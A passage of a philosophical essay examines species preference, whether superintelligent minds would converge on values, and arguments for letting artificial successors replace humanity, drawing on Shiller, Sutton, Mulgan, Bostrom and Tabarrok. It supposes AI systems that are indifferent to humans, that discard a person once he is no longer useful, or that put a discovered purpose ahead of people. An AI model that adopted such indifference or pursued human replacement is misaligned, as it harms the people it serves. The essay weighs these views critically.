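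The result depends on the victim being able to retaliate or leave. Otherwise, a robber gets 5 at every meeting and an honest trader's total never catches up. Pete is a victim with no such option on the farm, and humans would be too if they met the Gorgons. Cooperation can explain why powerful species might agree to respect one another, but it gives none of them a reason to protect the weak, as Hume saw when he discussed justice.

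A further difficulty is that a norm can help a group cooperate and still be terrible for some of its members. Yudkowsky's Babyeaters are honourable and peaceful among themselves, but eating children also solved a problem of cooperation for them. A parent who spared its own young took food from everyone else's, so the tribe punished such parents as cheats. The Babyeaters are fictional, so they are not evidence of what evolution tends to produce. Darwin's bees, who kill their brothers for the good of the hive, are a less exotic example of such a norm.

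### Will better minds find better values?

Believers in moral insight expect more than cooperation. They might say that people turned against slavery partly because they came to see that it was wrong, and that wiser minds would see more. The sorters reason about heaps in the same way, and they have made real progress too. Their mistake is to infer that reflection would lead every intelligent being to agree because it leads sorters to agree. Human moral progress might likewise come from working out what our shared values imply. To decide between these explanations, we would need to see where reflection leads minds that did not start with human values. Today's language models are a poor test because they learn from human writing.

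In *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press), the philosopher Tim Mulgan describes another way in which minds might converge. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because understanding the world helps it achieve whatever else it wants. A superintelligence, meaning a mind far beyond any human's, would want to understand the universe much better than we do. It might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of value, and perhaps this knowledge would lead any rational agent to give up its old goals. Artificial agents might change more than humans could, because they could reprogram themselves.

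Followers of Hume would doubt this, since they think that knowledge helps us satisfy our desires but does not by itself create new ones. If a sorter discovered that God had made the universe for the sake of music, she could still go back to sorting pebbles unless she already cared about God's purposes. Mulgan presents convergence only as a possibility, and it depends on the Kantian idea that some things are worth wanting whether or not we already want them.

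Mulgan's warning to humans is more persuasive. People who expect superintelligent minds to find the true values often assume that those values will include kindness to us. Mulgan calls this "illicitly anthropocentric". The purpose these minds discover might have nothing to do with humans, and even machines designed to be friendly might reluctantly put that purpose ahead of us. He adds that a machine can be reliably friendly only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals and see them fail. Such a machine would be a rational agent, and if Kant is right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents. Trying to build a friendly superintelligence might therefore leave us worse off than not trying.

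Bostrom has since proposed that advanced civilisations might share norms. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he suggests there may be a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. Its members might be distant civilisations, which are more likely to exist if the universe is very large. They might also be the beings running our world, if it is a simulation, or the gods of religious tradition. Civilisations too far apart to negotiate might still settle on common norms if each could predict how the others would reason. Bostrom thinks we may have moral and prudential reasons to respect such norms, and that we should approach the creation of superintelligence with humility towards the host.

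The members of the host may disagree, and Bostrom allows that they might work against one another. Prediction works best between minds that are alike, so a sorter might be able to coordinate with other sorters but not with a Babyeater. We would also need to find out what the norms were, and nobody has yet detected another civilisation.

Agreement among powerful civilisations would not make their norms just, either. Suppose a thousand Gorgon civilisations had agreed that they could experiment on anyone less intelligent than a Gorgon. Humans would be prudent to know about the agreement and perhaps to keep quiet, but the agreement would give us no reason to think the experiments were permissible. Bostrom's moral reasons therefore need other support, such as evidence that members of the host had reached their norms by good moral reasoning.

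### Priority, equal weight or indifference

Even if reflective minds converge, they might converge on giving human interests priority, the same weight as anyone else's, or no weight.

Human priority is the least likely result if an agent works out its values independently of us. The agent would have to conclude that absolute species preference is true, and a Gorgon could use any reason that defenders of that view have given so far to argue for putting Gorgons first. If the agent accepted relative species preference, it would favour its own kind. It might put humans first because humans had raised it or designed it to do so, but then its agreement would not be evidence that human priority is true.

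An agent that gave equal weight to like interests would care about Hugh's pain as much as its own. It wouldn't neglect humans, but other beings' interests could still outweigh theirs. If the agent could give either 10 units of well-being to Hugh or 1,000 to a Superhappy, it would help the Superhappy. It might also decide, as the Superhappies did, that we would be better off without some things we value. Since it would also care about Pete, it would probably object to most farms. A Kantian agent would protect humans differently, by refusing to use Hugh merely as a means even when doing so would produce more well-being overall.

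If the agent had begun as something like a sorter, the most informative result would be that it came to give everyone's good equal weight, because neither its earlier values nor a human upbringing would explain the change. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reasonably cite this as evidence that benevolence is a truth of reason, especially if the agent had nothing to gain by cooperating with us.

Caligula wants more suffering, so he is not indifferent to it. A sorter is indifferent to Hugh but not hostile to him, and would harm him only if he got in the way, for instance by building his house on a beach full of pebbles. It might treat him well for years if he was good at finding pebbles. But once it had a machine that could find them faster, it would have no further reason to keep him alive.

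## Replacing humanity with better successors

Most people would think it a disaster if a machine got rid of Hugh once he stopped being useful. According to Elon Musk, Google co-founder Larry Page was less troubled by the idea. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had helped to found, that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans.

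Accounts of the quarrel differ. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk testified that it happened in 2015. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* follows Walter Isaacson's biography, which describes an argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party. The two men may have argued more than once. In Isaacson's version, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, which is much milder than saying that human extinction would be fine.

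The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue, confirms in his book *Life 3.0* that Page made the accusation. But according to a summary of the book in Focus' *Цифрове життя*, Page was objecting to people who treat some forms of life as inferior merely because they are based on silicon rather than carbon. He was also confident that advanced AI would be good for humanity. Tegmark's account does not support the worst part of Musk's, because someone can believe that a silicon person's pain matters as much as Hugh's and still object to killing Hugh.

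Page does not appear to have given his own version in public. Business Today's *Larry Page once wanted Elon Musk to inherit his billions*, from November 2026, still relies on Musk's, which Musk told in support of his own lawsuit. The article also reports that in 2014 Page praised Musk's plan for a settlement on Mars, which would give humanity a second home if disaster struck the Earth. That praise is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to human survival.

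LifeSiteNews' *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to create a 'digital god'* quotes Musk accepting the label: "I'm fully a speciesist." But Isaacson also reports that Musk told Page human consciousness is a precious flicker of light in the universe. If consciousness is what makes humans precious, a conscious machine could preserve that value after humans are gone.

### Shiller's case for replacement

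The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, accepts that conclusion and argues that we should act on it. His argument, published in 2017, is roughly this:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds with every morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy. These beings could therefore have much better lives than ours.
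3. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up very much ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would support more well-being if they went to artificial beings instead of humans.
5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort.
6. So once we can make such beings, we should let them replace us.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation of humans might be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial successors for company. He claims that replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, but not that it is obligatory.

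Shiller defends the third premise by comparing benefits with harms. Suppose we keep burning coal for our own profit and leave a hotter world. The policy also affects who meets whom, and therefore who is born. People in the hotter world may owe their existence to the policy, so if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say the policy made them worse off. Most of us still think it is wrong. Shiller infers that we should care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. If this gives us a reason not to lower their well-being, he sees no good grounds for denying that it also gives us a reason to raise it.

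A hypothetical example shows how much is at stake on his view. Suppose a country's resources could support either 1,000 humans with 60 units of well-being each or 3,000 artificial beings with 90 units each. The humans would have 60,000 units in total, and the artificial beings 270,000. A defender of absolute species preference could still choose the humans, but only by giving each unit of their well-being more than 4.5 times the weight of an artificial being's.

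In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should also replace all animal life, because wild animals suffer so much. Impartiality would then require us to count Pete's interest in mud in full while he lived, but nobody would have a reason to breed another pig.

### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on machines that learn by trial and error, thinks succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no government or organisation can make humanity act as one, researchers will discover how intelligence works, they will go beyond human-level intelligence, and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time.

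This forecast does not show that the outcome would be good, just as predicting that a stronger army will win a war does not show that its victory would be good. Sutton therefore adds that we should look at AI from "the point of view of the universe". Sidgwick used this phrase to compare the good of different individuals, whereas Sutton uses it to describe a history in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life now produces intelligence by design. But a later stage in this history need not be better for anyone. If the designed minds felt nothing, Sidgwick would have counted their arrival as a loss.

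Sutton also told Patel that the current state of the world is "pretty bad", that we should not feel entitled to run things just because we were here first, and that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring. He agreed that change should be voluntary. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) still calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and recommends meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

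Sutton does not share Shiller's hope that humans will die out. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interviewer asked him whether humans would become irrelevant if his new company, Oak Lab, succeeded. He answered, "I don't think that's true at all," and said the world would become more interesting for them. The successors he envisions also include humans who have enhanced themselves with AI. Torres (2026) points out in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people who reject replacement by AI still want transformed humans to take over from our biological species. If Hugh could gradually become one of the successors, he would not have to make way for them, but a neighbour who refused the change might have to.

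### Which objections need species preference

We might reply to Shiller that humans matter more than any machine could, or that we owe it to our own kind to preserve our species. The first reply depends on absolute species preference, and the second on relative species preference. Shiller expects both replies and warns that attachment to our species can bias us, as attachment to a race or sex does. If impartiality is correct, neither reply succeeds.

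The objection to killing people does not depend on species. Equal consideration gives Hugh's interest in staying alive as much weight as any machine's. This counts heavily against the view that Musk attributes to Page, but Shiller's plan kills nobody. Under it, people would give up having children, which for many would be a great loss. Shiller's principle applies only if we would lose comparatively little, so he would have to show that artificial children could make up for most of that loss.

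Consent is a harder problem for Shiller. He accepts that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the choice to each of us. If 95 per cent of the world's eight billion people chose to have no children, and the rest and their descendants had just enough to replace themselves, there would still be about 400 million humans a few centuries later. A voluntary replacement would probably never be complete, and finishing it would require the force that he rejects.

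Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, raises a related worry that even optimistic visions of the future, in which AI rules us kindly, leave little room for human self-determination. Any self-governing community could make this complaint, whatever its species. A Kantian would give it great weight, while an equally impartial utilitarian would count only how losing control affects people's well-being.

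Someone can also be impartial and reject Shiller's third premise. Giving equal weight to like interests does not require us to create more beings with interests, because a successor we never make has no interests to neglect. Shiller would answer with his point about the hotter world, but burning the coal may be wrong because each generation owes the next a decent life. A child born into a ruined world could complain that she did not get one, whereas a child with an ordinarily good life could not complain that we failed to make a happier robot instead. Shiller could reply that it also seems wrong to give our descendants merely decent lives when we could easily give them wonderful ones. That is a good reply, but it supports improving human lives at least as naturally as ending them.

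He thinks it would be easier to design new beings than to improve ourselves, because evolution did not build our bodies for easy repair. Even perfected humans would need far more space and food than the new beings. So his argument depends on scarcity. If artificial beings could live on the Moon, where humans do badly, we could add their good lives to ours without replacing anybody.

### Whether the successors would be conscious, and better

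Doubt about whether the successors would be conscious is a serious objection even if species does not matter. If they felt nothing, they would have no well-being, and we would have exchanged 60,000 units for none. Shiller assumes that they would be conscious and argues for this only briefly. He says that if artificial parts can do what neurons do, we could build creatures that act as we do because of similar processes. We would then have much the same reason to think they have experiences as we have to think animals do. He grants that it is "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether they do.

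Replacement has the higher expected total on the invented numbers if the chance that the successors are conscious is above 22 per cent (60,000 divided by 270,000). An impartial agent who maximised only expected well-being might therefore accept a large risk of ending all human experience and leaving no conscious successors. But waiting a century would sacrifice little of a future that might last for millions of years, and we might learn more about consciousness in that time. Because extinction would be permanent, the possibility of learning more is a strong reason to wait.

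We might also be wrong about what makes a life better. Shiller describes successors who are wise, caring, loyal and good-humoured, all qualities humans admire. When critics suggest that struggle and failure give our lives depth, he replies that designers could include as much difficulty as was good for the successors. This assumes the designers would know the right amount. They might also overrate their own inventions, as people may overrate their own species.

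Talking to Sutton, Patel made a similar point without appealing to loyalty to humans. He said that the Nazis were human, but we would not want to hand the future to them. Someone in Russia in the 1900s could have agreed that the tsar governed badly and still wanted to know what kind of revolution would follow. Patel thought we should try to give AIs good values, as we do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values everyone could agree on. If there are none, we have more reason to care which values the successors have, because we cannot expect them to find the right ones on their own.

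Finally, we may have reason to keep something valuable even when we could replace it with something better. A family might keep its old dining table, for example, and Shiller considers comparing humanity with gorillas and blue whales. This reason can be impartial between species. A visitor from another planet could want humans to survive just as we want whales to survive, without thinking that humans or whales matter more than its own species. But it is a reason to value humanity itself in addition to the interests of individual humans, so someone who thinks only well-being matters cannot accept it.

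Shiller replies that artificial beings could be far more varied than we are, and that a few small communities would be enough to preserve our species. With a tenth of the resources in the earlier example, 100 humans could survive, and the total would fall from 270,000 to 249,000. If preserving humanity is worth at least that loss of 21,000, we should not let it die out. But this would not justify keeping billions of us unless we also valued particular languages, cities and ways of life that a small community could not sustain.

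### If other civilisations could take our place

Humanity's successors might already exist on other planets. Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, asks how this would affect Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

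Tabarrok supposes that astronomers find a civilisation on a nearby planet. The galaxy would then probably contain many others, and one of them would eventually settle the space we left empty. If alien lives matter as much as ours, he argues, our extinction would make little difference to the distant future. Most of the loss would then be the deaths of the first 99 per cent of humanity.

This conclusion requires an almost perfect replacement. Suppose all the people now alive together count for 1 unit and humanity's potential future counts for 1,000. The smaller war destroys 0.99 units if the survivors recover. The table gives the further loss if the war kills everyone instead.

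| Share of the lost future that others would supply | Further loss if nobody survives |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000.01 |
| 90% | 100.01 |
| 99% | 10.01 |
| 100% | 0.01 |

With these invented figures, Parfit's comparison still holds unless others would supply more than 99.9 per cent of what we would have achieved. In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, William Kiely argued that humans could create enormous value in our own solar system before meeting anyone else. Charlie Guthmann replied that cutting the value of human survival by a factor of ten, as in the second row, could still change which dangers we should work on first.

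The share depends on how much space the others would fill and how good their lives would be, so it depends partly on moral convergence. David Mathers thought humans were more likely than aliens to create what we consider valuable, because our idea of value is a human one. Arepo, a commenter, replied that if there are moral truths, aliens are as likely to discover them as we are, and that if there are none, our own descendants would probably abandon our values over billions of years. Another commenter, Linch, thought human values were more likely than alien ones to develop into something he could endorse, and gave the example of aliens who might think it acceptable to torture their children.

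If intelligent species do converge on the same values, human extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but much of the long-term loss would disappear. The case against convergence makes this hard to rely on. Without convergence, aliens might fill the galaxy with lives that we would consider worthless or horrible, which would give us a strong reason to want humans to survive. That reason would favour anyone with good values, so it would not be a preference for our own species. Singer, for example, could prefer kind aliens to humans who kept factory farms forever. Arepo's point about our descendants weakens the case for humans, but our descendants would at least start from values we share.

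Geoffrey Miller added that aliens might have different experiences from ours even if they had similar values. They might be as happy and kind as we are, but nobody would ever again hear music as Hugh does. An impartial agent could regret that loss for the same reason it might want to preserve whales, though it would have to decide how much weight to give the loss.

Tabarrok concludes that finding aliens should make people who care equally about all species and all future generations more willing to take risks with technologies such as AI that could either destroy us or make life far better. Greg Colbourn objected that an AI that destroyed us might spread beyond Earth. A nuclear war would leave the rest of the galaxy to others, but a machine whose only goal was to make correct heaps of pebbles could use up the pebbles on Earth and then take those on other planets.
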